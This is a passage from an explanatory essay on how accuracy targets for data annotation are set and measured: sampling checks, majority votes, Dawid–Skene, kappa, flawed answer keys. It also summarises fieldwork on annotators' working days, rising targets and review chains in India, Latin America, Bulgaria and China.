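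A client who wants proof of 99 percent accuracy from a small sample in practice requires the supplier to be far more accurate than that. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the labels in a large batch are wrong, the client could check 299 labels and accept the batch only if all are correct, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But a batch that is 99.5 percent accurate would pass this check only 22 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the supplier could make only about one error per 5,800 labels. The client could check a larger sample and allow some errors, but would then have to pay for the additional checks.

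Industrial sampling plans are also meant to influence the producer. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) lets a client reduce checks on a reliable supplier and tighten them when faults increase. ANSI, the American standards institute, which sells the same document, says its purpose is to apply the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to the producer. A factory can respond by adjusting a machine, but in annotation the pressure falls on people, whose responses researchers have documented in fieldwork.

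### Majority votes

If three annotators label an image independently and each is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3(0.9²)(0.1) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Five such annotators would reach 99.1 percent. This is an attractive way to meet a 99 percent target, but it costs five times as much. Training experiments test whether the money would be better spent on new images.

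The gain shrinks quickly if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the images fool every annotator, and each annotator is 94.7 percent accurate on the rest, which still makes each one right 90 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent if their errors were independent, and adding more annotators cannot raise accuracy above 95 percent.

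A majority vote also gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Test items could identify the careful one, but they require reference answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates without reference answers. They were working on patient records, where doctors may disagree and nobody knows the true answer.

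### The Dawid–Skene algorithm, step by step

Suppose annotators A, B and C each look at 200 images and say whether a car partly hides a pedestrian.

| Answers | Images |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 22 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 42 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 42 |

To keep the arithmetic short, half of the images in each row have "yes" as the majority answer and half have "no", so one accuracy figure per annotator is enough. The full algorithm estimates a separate set of error rates for each true category, since an annotator may recognise visible pedestrians reliably but miss hidden ones.

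The algorithm starts by treating the majority answer as true. A matches it on 178 of 200 images, or 89 percent, and B and C each match it on 158, or 79 percent.

It then uses these figures to re-estimate the correct label for every image. For example, A may say "yes" to an image while the other two say "no". If the correct label is "yes", A is right and both others are wrong, and the probability of these answers is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.039. If the correct label is "no", the probability is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.069. A's answer therefore has a 36 percent chance of being right (0.039 divided by the sum of the two).

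Next, the algorithm recalculates each annotator's accuracy using these probabilities instead of the majority answers. If A has a 36 percent chance of being right about an image, that image counts as 0.36 of a correct answer for A and 0.64 for each of the others. The algorithm then uses the new accuracies to recalculate the probabilities for the images, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

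| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Final | 95.0% | 70.0% | 77.7% |

By the third round, A's answer is slightly more likely than the majority's on the 22 disputed images, and by the end it is clearly more likely. The first table shows why. A agrees with each of the others on 68 percent of the images, but B and C agree with each other on only 58 percent. If their mistakes are independent, A must be the most accurate. The majority vote is then right on about 89 percent of the images and the algorithm on 95 percent.

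Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds it up by choosing a single answer for each image in every round instead of keeping probabilities. The shortcut would fail in this example because A's 36 percent chance would count as zero after the first round, so the majority answers would remain and the calculation would stop.

A more serious problem arises when B and C make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same colleague trained them. Suppose their answers are always identical and right 80 percent of the time, while A works independently and is right 95 percent of the time. All three would agree on 154 images, and B and C would outvote A on the other 46. The algorithm would rate B and C at 100 percent and A at 77 percent.

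The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the workforce. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), Dawid–Skene does better when spammers outnumber the annotators who know the answers, because it can identify those annotators. Majority voting can do better when there are two types of items and some annotators are expert in only one, because Dawid–Skene gives those annotators' labels the same weight on both types.

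Dataset makers rarely use the algorithm or related methods. In their survey of text datasets, Klie and colleagues found only three that reported combining labels with a probabilistic model. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes a ready-made package for the statistical language R, so a lack of tools isn't the obstacle. But many projects buy only one label per item, which leaves them with nothing to combine.

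### Agreement by chance

When two annotators label the same images, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage they label the same way. This percentage can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose A and B check 1,000 images for partly hidden pedestrians.

| | B: hidden | B: not hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hidden** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A: not hidden** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
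| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 940 of 1,000 images, or 94 percent. But if each had marked a random 5 percent of the images "hidden" without looking at them, both would have chosen "hidden" for 0.25 percent of the images and "not hidden" for 90.25 percent, so they would still have agreed on 90.5 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Klie and colleagues give its formula as

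κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

If half of the images were hidden cases, the same 94 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. The low score reflects a real problem in the table, because B confirms only 20 of the 50 pedestrians that A marks as hidden.

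An annotator who never marked anybody as hidden would agree with A on 95 percent of the images, which is more than B does and meets the figure that HabileData advertises, but would have a kappa of zero.

Kappa is also easy to misread as accuracy. Two annotators who each err independently on 3.1 percent of images would produce exactly this table if about 2 percent of the pedestrians were really hidden. Each would be nearly 97 percent accurate, enough to meet a client's 95 percent target. Yet about 30 of the 50 pedestrians each annotator marks as hidden would be in plain view, so a program learning to recognize hidden pedestrians would get mostly wrong examples.

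For more than two annotators, or when some labels are missing, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha. Khan cites 0.80 as Krippendorff's rule of thumb for reliable data. In the example, A and B would need to agree on 98.1 percent of the images to reach a kappa of 0.80, but if half of the pedestrians were hidden, 90 percent would be enough. A contract that requires the same percentage agreement for every category therefore sets very different standards for rare and common ones.

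### When the answer key is wrong

If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, an annotator who labels everything correctly scores 97 percent. On a test of 100 items drawn from a large pool, with a pass mark of 99, this annotator would pass 19 percent of the time.

A colleague who had learned to repeat the answer key's errors, which affect 3 percent of items, and who got another 2 percent wrong would have a true accuracy of 95 percent. Their score would be 98 percent, a point higher than the perfect annotator's. If the company pays bonuses for high scores or removes people with low ones, it rewards copying the errors. An annotator who already labels every item correctly can score above 97 percent only by copying them.

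The answer key used by Khan's team can change, because the doctors and other trusted people who supply the reference answers continue to correct them after a recording has become a test item. The system therefore saves a copy of the answer when the item enters a batch and never changes the score afterwards. This protects annotators from having their scores lowered retroactively, but it also preserves a low score if the saved answer was wrong. Letting annotators challenge test items would fix this, provided they could see which items they had failed.

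### Independence and a single true answer

Most of these calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if mistakes are independent. Annotators who share a guideline, a trainer and the same pre-labels will often make the same mistakes. Repeated checks of the same items also provide less information than the same number of checks on different items. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) notes that four people who each look for the same 100 flaws in images provide less information than one person who looks for 400 different flaws.

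The sampling problem has a fairly simple remedy. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend drawing whole images rather than single boxes, and whole sentences rather than single words or phrases, because errors within the same image or sentence tend to depend on one another. The reviewer problem is harder to fix, since a company can't easily find people who know the guideline but didn't learn it from the same source.

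Accuracy also changes over time. Klie and colleagues list tiredness, distraction, practice and revised guidelines among the reasons. A test taken in the morning may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of labels made at the end of a long shift. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that annotators may also recognise repeated test items and warn one another about them. Their scores then no longer measure how they treat ordinary work.

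The formulas also assume that each item has one true answer, which is often doubtful when annotators compare chatbot responses. The screened annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, the rate expected if equally careful people split 84 to 16 on every comparison (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). An annotator who reported their own preference would then match the majority on 84 percent of comparisons. To reach a target of 95 percent, they would have to report what they expected most other people to prefer.

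## Fieldwork on the working day in annotation companies

For annotators, an accuracy target means finishing a set number of images by evening and correcting a list of mistakes the next morning. Two studies of Indian companies describe this in enough detail to reconstruct the working day.

Wang and colleagues interviewed the 25 annotators by video between December 2020 and July 2021. They also spoke to ten industry experts, most of them managers at annotation companies in Asia and Africa, and to twelve practitioners, mainly engineers and product managers who relied on labelled data. The pandemic kept the researchers out of the offices, so they did not observe anyone annotating.

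*Making Data Work Count* adds direct observation. Its first author, Srravya Chandhiramowuli, spent 160 hours between June and August 2022 at two centres that worked for one company. She sat with annotators, joined training sessions and team meetings, and talked to people at lunch and on the bus. The company took part because it wanted to learn about good practice in its centres, and a company with more to hide might have refused. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Ding Wang of Google is an author of both.

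### From morning corrections to evening review

At the companies that Wang and colleagues describe, the team leader begins the day by checking what is unfinished. Annotators first correct the labels that a reviewer has sent back, then start on new images. In the evening, a reviewer collects the work and marks the errors for the next morning.

Corrected labels don't count towards the daily target. A target of 65 images in eight hours gives an annotator a little over seven minutes for each. An hour of corrections cuts that to under six and a half minutes, leaving less time to avoid new mistakes, unless the annotator stays late. Annotators reported spending 8 to 10 hours a day on tasks, sometimes 12, and all said they got no pay for the extra hours. The employer therefore pays nothing extra for corrections, and has less reason to spend money on clearer instructions that would prevent the mistakes.

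A team leader at one of the two centres in *Making Data Work Count* watched for workers rushing after a slow start. If someone had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning, against a daily target of 250, he expected more errors in the afternoon. This is an experienced supervisor's impression, and neither study measured errors hour by hour.

Reviewers have even less time per image. One reviewer usually handles four or five annotators and has to check every attribute in every file. A senior reviewer then checks a random sample, and the project manager does a last check before delivery, when accuracy is around 98 percent. One annotator put the reviewers' target at 250 images a day, which allows less than two minutes per image. If each image had 40 attributes, as in the earlier street-image example, the reviewer would have under three seconds per attribute.

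Even at that speed, a reviewer would fall behind. Four annotators who each finish 65 images a day produce 260, and five produce 325. The targets come from one interviewee and the staffing ratio is a general figure, so perhaps no single team had exactly this mismatch. But reviewers who work this fast will probably miss subtle errors, and the 98 percent figure can only reflect the errors that somebody noticed.

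Three annotators said their companies asked for zero errors, and one explained that the target depended on what the client expected. Because reviewers also make some correct labels wrong, a team with this target will miss it on most days, even when its work is good.

### Rising targets

Team leaders set the daily target using past projects and the client's deadline, or a trial. In one kind of trial, a strong, an average and a weak annotator labelled a random sample, and their average output became the target for everyone. Some companies used the average of a whole team instead. Annotators had no say in the target, and those slower than average struggled to reach it.

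Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could meet it. The annotator who reported the target of 65 images had started at 30, which rose to 40 the next week and later to 50. Over an eight-hour day, going from 30 images to 65 cut the time for each one from 16 minutes to just over seven.

Some of this increase reflects ordinary learning. One annotator spent two weeks working out the software's keyboard shortcuts, which the training hadn't covered, and became much faster. Another found that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through the whole folder before labelling the first image, and then scanned each image from one side to the other. This method takes time, and if the company uses all the time saved by shortcuts for more images, annotators have none of it left for careful scanning. Wang and colleagues give no error rates for the weeks at 30 and at 65 images, so it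 is unclear whether accuracy suffered.

Some companies also set the same target for very different tasks. Drawing boxes around the pedestrians in an image takes far less time than semantic segmentation, in which the annotator assigns every part of the image to a category such as tree, road or pavement. One annotator had to complete the same number of images for both tasks, and said the team sometimes missed the target on segmentation. Several others said they preferred "easy tasks", meaning quick ones. Annotators also missed targets because of unclear instructions, poor images and awkward software, which they could do little about.

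When the interviewers asked what happened to people who missed the target, one annotator answered "nothing", but added that the unfinished work stayed with them. Those who regularly met the target got praise in a meeting or an email, but no bonus.

Chandhiramowuli and Chaudhuri's *Match Made by Humans* describes a start-up in Bangalore that compares prices across online shops and employs about 30 in-house annotators to decide whether two listings show the same product. Chandhiramowuli worked there as an intern for six weeks in 2021. Every month a team leader emailed a ranking of the whole team, based on output and error rate, with the top three names in green and the bottom three in red. The top three could earn cash rewards, and the ranking also affected promotions.

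One team leader said that people worked seven or eight hours on days when they had a difficult client's products, and nine or ten when the products were easy. The ranking covered the whole month, so extra hours on easy products raised a worker's position, and the extra effort went to the products that needed it least. The same team leader told people to ignore output and concentrate on accuracy, but the ranking counted both.

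### Bargaining over minutes

At the two centres in *Making Data Work Count*, annotators entered their output in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team leader reminded them that they had to complete at least 25 tasks an hour before they could leave for lunch.

Hourly targets don't suit every project. One team of nearly 100 people supported shops without checkouts, where cameras and sensors record what customers take and software charges them for it. When the software's result was uncertain, an annotator in India watched the video and corrected the bill. Six tasks might arrive in one hour and 20 in the next, so the centre measured the average time per task (average handling time) and compared it with a baseline agreed with the client.

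The next day, team leaders received a table showing the average time for each type of task and each person, in green if it met the baseline and in red if it didn't. *Making Data Work Count* reproduces a week of this table, with figures altered to protect the client. In it, the baseline for checking a bill is 4.9 minutes, and the team's average is between 5.6 and 7.2 minutes on all seven days. The figures are only illustrative, but they show a weakness of the format. When a whole team misses the same baseline for a week, the baseline may well be wrong, but the table marks the team's average in the same red as a slow worker's.

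The centres worked out a baseline or hourly target by benchmarking. Annotators worked on a new kind of task for about an hour, and the centre averaged their output and sent the result to the client for approval. On a mapping project, the team measured 50 tasks an hour, but the client had tried some samples itself and expected 60 to 70. That would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60 seconds.

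Clients also asked for higher targets, arguing that earlier labels had improved their algorithm. This can be fair, because checking a good pre-label is quicker than labelling from scratch. But as a model learns to handle the easy cases, the cases left for annotators may take longer.

An hour's trial also leaves out fatigue. A senior manager at the company complained that clients don't acknowledge that annotators repeat the task all day, and said "you cannot keep delivering the same count." Chandhiramowuli's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* reports that another manager gave six seconds as the "industry standard" for drawing a box. That is 600 boxes an hour, or 4,800 in eight hours without a pause. The remark suggests what pace a supplier may feel it has to match, though it doesn't prove that the whole industry uses this figure.

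While their teams resisted high targets, managers were asking the same clients for more work, which gave them a reason not to push back too hard. One centre started with five people on a large company's project in 2012 and had more than 1,500 working for that client ten years later. A manager who hopes for that kind of growth may accept a target of 60 tasks an hour when the team has measured a rate of 50.

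The pressure for accuracy sometimes came from the annotation centre itself. The client with the checkout-free shops paid for a fixed number of annotators and no reviewers, but the centre checked every submitted task at its own expense and reported 99.5 percent accuracy. Its manager presented this result at a quarterly meeting and proposed that the client pay for dedicated reviewers. He said the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time, and the client had not yet replied to the proposal. The figure is weak evidence of how accurate the labels were, because it came from the centre's own reviewers and the centre was using it to seek more business.

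### Errors and goodwill on a personal record

Whenever a reviewer at the two centres changed an annotator's verdict, the system recorded the original as the annotator's error. The centres then used these records to calculate each person's accuracy rate, a method that assumes the reviewer is always right.

The reviewer in the mathematical example catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct labels. If an annotator gets 97 of every 100 labels right, this reviewer will record an average of 2.1 real errors and 0.97 false ones per 100 labels. The recorded accuracy of 96.9 percent is very close to the true 97 percent. But nearly a third of the recorded errors are correct labels, and an annotator who tries to learn from them will learn some wrong rules.

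The centres combined accuracy, speed and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Managers judged goodwill by whether a person was compliant, took on tasks readily, supported teammates and was "flexible", and by whether they often requested time off or took unplanned leave. An annotator who labels carefully but often falls ill could therefore score lower than a less accurate colleague who never misses a shift. This makes the score a poor measure of label quality, though it may help managers fill shifts.

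Annotators can also learn from review. At the Bangalore start-up, a senior colleague went through Chandhiramowuli's work every evening while she was new and explained each mistake. Once, she had matched two watches with the same brand, model and dial. He pointed out that the second hand was yellow on one and white on the other, and added that with ripped jeans she should check whether the tear was above or below the knee. She had not known she was supposed to look so closely.

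These conversations took up much of the colleague's time, but they gave her the reason for each correction, which she could apply to the next product. An entry in an error log doesn't do this unless somebody also explains it. (Controlled experiments are better suited to showing whether review improves the labels.)

*Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI* (Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli, 2024) describes a team at a start-up that had to keep its accuracy at 95 percent or above, the figure the start-up promised its customers. One executive said that no machine-learning model could reach that figure at the time, so people had to make up the difference. On her first day, Chandhiramowuli failed to match any of the 20 products her colleague gave her, although the start-up's executives described the work as something anyone could do.

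### The case of the dry grass

An annotator told Wang and colleagues about a project in which his team had to label the grass beside roads. The client rejected the finished work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline hadn't asked them to.

The annotator also found it hard to tell dry grass from gravel. He said he could do it in pictures taken in summer, but the images covered all seasons. He also doubted that the distinction always mattered. The car was supposed to stay at least 30 centimetres from any object it detected, so if a fence stood beside the road, the car would never reach the ground behind the fence. His superiors dismissed this argument as laziness.

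He may have been wrong about the engineering, since he knew little about how the client would use the labels. The client's account is missing, but a developer might have a good reason to distinguish gravel, which a car can often drive on, from vegetation. Even so, the client could have treated the distinction as a new instruction and paid for the additional work. Instead, it called the labels faulty, so the team had to correct them as rework.

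The case shows how an accuracy rate can fall without any change in the quality of the work. A label that grouped dry grass with gravel was correct under the original guideline but an error under the client's later reading of it. A manager who saw only the accuracy rate might have concluded that the team had become careless.

Annotators' suggestions seldom got as far as the client. They told their team leader, who passed on only the problems that nobody in the company could solve. Only one of the 25 described a success: he proposed a magnifying-glass icon for enlarging small images, and the client added it to its software. Among the twelve practitioners, one worked at a company that regularly told annotators how their labels had improved its model. (Fieldwork in China, Latin America, Europe and Madagascar looks more closely at who decides which label is correct.)

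### Joint work and skipped tasks

Annotators at the two centres often turned their screens towards a neighbour for a second opinion on, for example, whether a shopper was taking an apple or putting it back, or whether a blurred bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. Many of the products came from countries where the annotators had never shopped, so a colleague who had seen a product before could save them from guessing.

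In one video, an adult entered a checkout-free shop with three children, who ran between the aisles and put things in the basket. The adult put several items back. Three or four annotators worked on the video together. Each followed one child and noted what stayed in the basket, and then they worked out the final bill together. An annotator working alone would have had to watch the recording several times or try to follow everyone at once.

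The centre's records credited each verdict to a single annotator, so the time others spent helping didn't count towards their own output, although a team leader might remember it when judging their goodwill. Chandhiramowuli and her co-authors didn't compare the accuracy of joint and individual work. Still, it is reasonable to think that the group was more likely to get the bill right than one hurried person, and that a system that discourages such help probably loses some accuracy.

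Joint work does have a drawback for majority votes, since two neighbours who settle on an answer together are no longer voting independently.

Accuracy scores also gave annotators a reason to avoid difficult tasks. One annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. She asked her colleagues, who read the descriptions and weren't sure either. One of them advised her to press "Skip Task", because if their accuracy dropped, their superiors would call a meeting and lecture them.

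Annotators can raise their accuracy rate by skipping ambiguous products, although this improves no labels and leaves the skipped products unlabeled. Suppose 950 of 1,000 products are easy and annotators get 99 percent of them right, while the other 50 are ambiguous and they get 60 percent right. Their accuracy is about 97 percent if they label everything and 99 percent if they skip the ambiguous products.

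Skipping can be the honest choice when a listing doesn't contain the answer. But the client needs to know whether the annotator lacked information or was protecting a score, and it can't tell which from a skipped task. The client in this project was paying for human judgement on products its software couldn't match, so the skipped products were probably among those for which it most needed an answer.

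### Promotion, pay and pride

Despite the pressure, most of the annotators who spoke to Wang and colleagues were fairly positive about the job. Those with permanent positions had a fixed salary and benefits such as insurance and a pension, which platforms don't offer to independent contractors. The two centres Chandhiramowuli visited were in smaller cities and towns and gave young graduates a chance of office work close to home. More than half of the centres' employees were women.

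Of the 25 annotators, 22 had been promoted at least once, typically to reviewer after about six months, though one was promoted after three. Only two had risen above senior reviewer. One annotator said her pay had increased only when she was promoted. Managers said people usually stayed for 12 to 18 months.

This turnover also affects the labels. A reviewer may have only half a year more experience than the annotators whose work they judge. When annotators leave after about a year, the company loses what they have learned about unusual cases, much of it from colleagues rather than from the guideline. Annotators also said that some companies preferred beginners because they cost less. A company that replaces its experienced staff will need more checking to reach the 98 percent accuracy it demands.

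Many annotators took pride in accurate work. One explained that if the labels were wrong, the car would make wrong predictions, so the team had to do exactly what the client asked. Another simply enjoyed a video project because it let her see snow. The annotators complained mostly about the pace, the monotony and the lack of prospects, and few objected to the demand for accuracy itself.

More than half of the annotators had seen the job as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. One of the 25 had moved into data science, thanks to online courses rather than his annotation experience. Such moves had once been easier at the Bangalore start-up. When it had about 30 employees in a single room, one annotator worked 16 or 17 hours a day, finishing his annotation work in half a day and spending the rest learning from the programmers next to him. He joined the data engineering team after two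 years.

As the start-up grew, it separated the teams, sent some of the work to outside suppliers and hired new annotators through an agency. Contractors heard that they might become permanent after about six months, but at least four had waited for more than a year. By 2021, an annotator had almost no chance of changing teams within three years. The programmers no longer sat next to annotators who could tell them why a product was hard to match.

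### Accounts from 2026

More recent reports describe much the same working day. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs On Women's Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* (2026) mentions the six-second box again, along with centres where annotators complete 120 tasks an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and have strict limits on bathroom breaks. Some annotators finish their hourly target a few minutes early and take a "micro break". They have good reason to keep this quiet, since a company that notices could raise the target.

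BehanBox also reports that employers place little value on annotation experience. One woman in Hyderabad has traced so many roads that she can find her way around parts of London from memory. Another asked her company for a certificate covering only one of her two years there, because two years without promotion would look like stagnation. The article draws heavily on Chandhiramowuli's research, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

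ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* (a lakh is 100,000) draws on reporters' visits to annotation companies near Delhi. Workers at one company hand in their phones at the gate and have 30 minutes for lunch. If they return a minute late, a shared spreadsheet turns red. They earn 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month, and a man with four years' experience earns 17,000. An annotator in Gurugram said that software tracks her speed, accuracy and productivity.

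A sister firm of the company with the timed lunches told ThePrint that it collects phones to protect clients' confidential data. It denied a worker's claim that taking three days' leave in a row leads to dismissal. ThePrint's report supports the earlier accounts of close monitoring, but it gives no accuracy rates and does not mention rework or rising targets, so it can't show whether those practices have changed.

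The actual targets have very likely risen, since pre-labels like those in Jiangsu let an annotator get through many more images than the 65 a day reported in the earlier interviews. If a target rises only as fast as the pre-labels improve, the annotator may be no more rushed than before, but if it rises faster, the annotator will have less time to notice the model's mistakes.

*Beyond the Label, Repairing Data Work, Rethinking AI* (Chandhiramowuli, 2026) discusses an Indian initiative that organises the work differently. It builds datasets for online safety systems by asking people most affected by online abuse to contribute examples and label them. It treats these contributors as experts and lets them do more than complete separate tasks. The project has yet to settle what fair pay for this work would be or how much say the contributors should have over the finished dataset.

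## Fieldwork on who decides which label is correct

When annotators at a company in Buenos Aires are unsure about a label, they ask a reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't know either, the question goes to the team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client, whose answer settles it. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) traced this chain of command at two annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria.

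The researchers did the fieldwork in June and July 2019. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, whom it paid by the picture. The researchers also interviewed managers at three larger annotation companies and staff of a Berlin firm that buys labels. But the Berlin firm wasn't a client of any of these companies, so the study has no account from the clients whose decisions it describes.

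### A gas station without a guideline

Clients normally supply the categories. In one project in Buenos Aires, a large local corporation left the choice of categories to the annotators, who had to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station. The corporation had given the same job to several annotation companies and planned to hire the one that did best.

Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first hour of video together. They tried to count everything at once, and within minutes some had lost track. The leader then suggested agreeing on categories so that each person could count only one. They chose cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They also wondered whether an SUV was a car, and whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

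The team couldn't answer these questions from the video. An owner may need SUVs counted separately from small cars to predict fuel sales, but not to decide how many pumps to open. The team didn't know what the client wanted the figures for. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. A rival that counted less carefully but guessed the client's priorities better might have won the contract.

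Giving each annotator one category saved time, but nobody else checked that annotator's count. The analyst said there were too few reviewers and the client wouldn't pay for cross-checks. She still wanted to offer the client detailed quality figures, because clients who received them would probably buy more hours. A company in this position has a commercial reason to report accuracy even when it can hardly measure it.

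Miceli and colleagues asked people at both companies, and the managers elsewhere, what quality meant. In varying words, they all said it meant doing what the client expects. The reviewer who described the chain of command had once been sure of her interpretation, but when the client told her it was all wrong, she concluded that she had been mistaken all along. Perhaps she had, since the client's instructions on that project were clear. But under this definition of quality, she would have had to conclude the same even if the client had misread the image.

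### Seven ethnicities

One project in Sofia was for a facial recognition system on mobile phones. In instructions sent by email, the client asked annotators to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The age groups overlapped at 2, 16 and 65, so a two-year-old could be labeled either a baby or a boy. The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican.

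The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where almost all of the company's annotators came from. An annotator labeling the face of someone from their own region would have had to choose "Caucasian" or a less accurate category. The label would count as correct as long as the reviewer chose the same category.

The annotators told the researchers that the work was easy. The annotator who managed the project zoomed in on the area around one person's eyes to show how he recognised people over 65. He said nobody had asked him any questions about the project. The founder said of clients' instructions, "we usually obey everything that they say."

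Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories that people come to accept as natural. They may well be right, but the interviews in Sofia are weak evidence of what the annotators privately thought, because most of the annotators spoke limited English and the founder had proposed whom to interview. Freelancers who depend on the next order also have reason not to criticise a client.

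Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) lists other ways requesters impose their view of the data, including labelling software with fixed categories, platforms that accept no feedback and scores for workers' "accuracy". If the software offers only seven ethnicities, an annotator who thinks none of them fits can't record that opinion, and the dataset will contain no sign of it.

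### Four checks and a threshold

Chinese annotation centres have turned this kind of accuracy into an elaborate procedure. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork at several sites in China. An earlier paper from the project, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), relies largely on nine weeks its first author, Ben Zefeng Zhang, spent as an intern in an annotation centre, along with 16 interviews.

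Accuracy meant different things in voice recognition, computer vision and generative AI, but every project also had to reach one overall rate, usually above 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this "unifying accuracy". A worker who had been both an annotator and a reviewer said that some clients set it at 98 percent and others at 99. For him, "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." People in Buenos Aires and Sofia gave nearly the same definition.

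In a typical order, a client passes the data to an intermediary, who passes it to the labelling company. A reviewer checks the annotator's finished labels and returns them if there are several errors or if the accuracy rate seems too low. A quality inspector then checks them again. Inspectors appointed by the client do the last check, and sometimes also use an algorithm to test whether the data makes a model perform well enough. If the labels fail at any stage, they go back for correction or the whole project counts as a failure.

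The algorithmic test can catch errors that people overlook, but it may also fail good labels. A model can perform badly because it was trained on too few images or on images that are too similar. If the client blames the labels, annotators will have to redo correct work.

Companies enforce the thresholds by deducting pay, suspending annotators and making them retrain without pay. Annotators therefore bear much of the cost of an error, even when an ambiguous guideline caused it. Zhang and colleagues found that managers combined factory-style supervision with the game-like incentives of online gig work. The workers got neither the social benefits of a factory job nor the flexibility of gig work.

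The pressure also led annotators to defer to machines. They often treated a model's output as a possible arbiter of the right answer, and sometimes followed it against their own judgement. This can be a sensible way to avoid a penalty, particularly if the reviewer sees the same output or the client will test the labels with an algorithm. But if a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and both annotator and reviewer defer to it, the mistake enters the next model's training data as a correct label. The fieldwork doesn't measure how often this happens. (Experiments with pre-labels test it directly.)

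### Precision labor and performative accuracy

Zhang and colleagues use the term "precision labor" for the hidden work of "erasing the messy, ambiguous, and uncertain aspects of technology production" so that the technology looks objective. An annotator does precision labor when they mark a blurred shape as a pedestrian, have the label returned twice and attend an unpaid session on blurred shapes. The finished dataset contains a definite answer without any record of the doubt.

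They use "performative accuracy" to mean that clients, managers and inspectors produce accuracy by choosing a threshold, deciding whose verdict counts and repeating the checks until the figure is high enough. On this view, accuracy isn't simply a property of the labels. A batch can honestly reach 99 percent when the client's inspectors check it and score lower when another group of equally competent people does.

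For *Good for tech* (2023), Di Wu studied a team of disabled annotators who worked for a large Chinese technology company, through 19 remote interviews and two field trips between 2020 and 2021. Some of them judged whether a person had clearly spoken the phrase that wakes a smart speaker. If a reviewer's spot check put a set of clips below 98 percent accuracy, the whole set was sent back. One annotator said "there is no standard," because a hurried phrase that sounded clear to him might sound unclear to the reviewer. The team learned to judge clips as the reviewer would, even when they heard them differently.

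It is easy to see why they had to. Suppose that 90 percent of the clips are clear and everybody agrees on them, while a careful annotator and a careful reviewer agree on 70 percent of the rest. The annotator's accuracy rate is then

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97

The set fails, even though an outsider might not be able to show that the annotator made any mistake. The annotator must match the reviewer on 80 percent of the unclear clips to reach 98 percent overall, and on 90 percent of them to reach 99 percent. Beyond a certain point, a stricter target rewards annotators for predicting the reviewer's labels rather than for listening carefully.

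### Whether the extra work is unnecessary

Zhang and colleagues also argue that precision labor is often unnecessary. This is harder to establish than that the work exists or that it does harm.

To test whether the final inspection is worthwhile, a researcher could keep a copy of each batch from before the inspection and compare it with the version delivered to the client. Independent experts would judge every changed label without knowing which version came first. The researcher would also train the same model separately on each version and compare the results on its intended task. If the inspection mostly replaced one defensible label with another and the two models performed equally well, the inspection was a waste of time. If it removed clear errors or prevented a few dangerous mistakes, it may have been worthwhile. Testing the penalties would require comparing similar teams with and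 without pay deductions.

Observation and interviews can show that annotators found retraining excessive, hid their frustration and lost income, and that the client's threshold led to these problems. But ethnographic fieldwork can't show how many errors would have remained without the extra checks, because it isn't designed to make that comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that precision labor harms workers, but much weaker evidence that the same data could have been made without it.

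A check can be necessary and still be unfair. If a client really needs 99 percent accuracy, it can pay annotators for the retraining and the second attempt, and the case for paying them doesn't depend on whether the target is arbitrary.

### The case for a single rule

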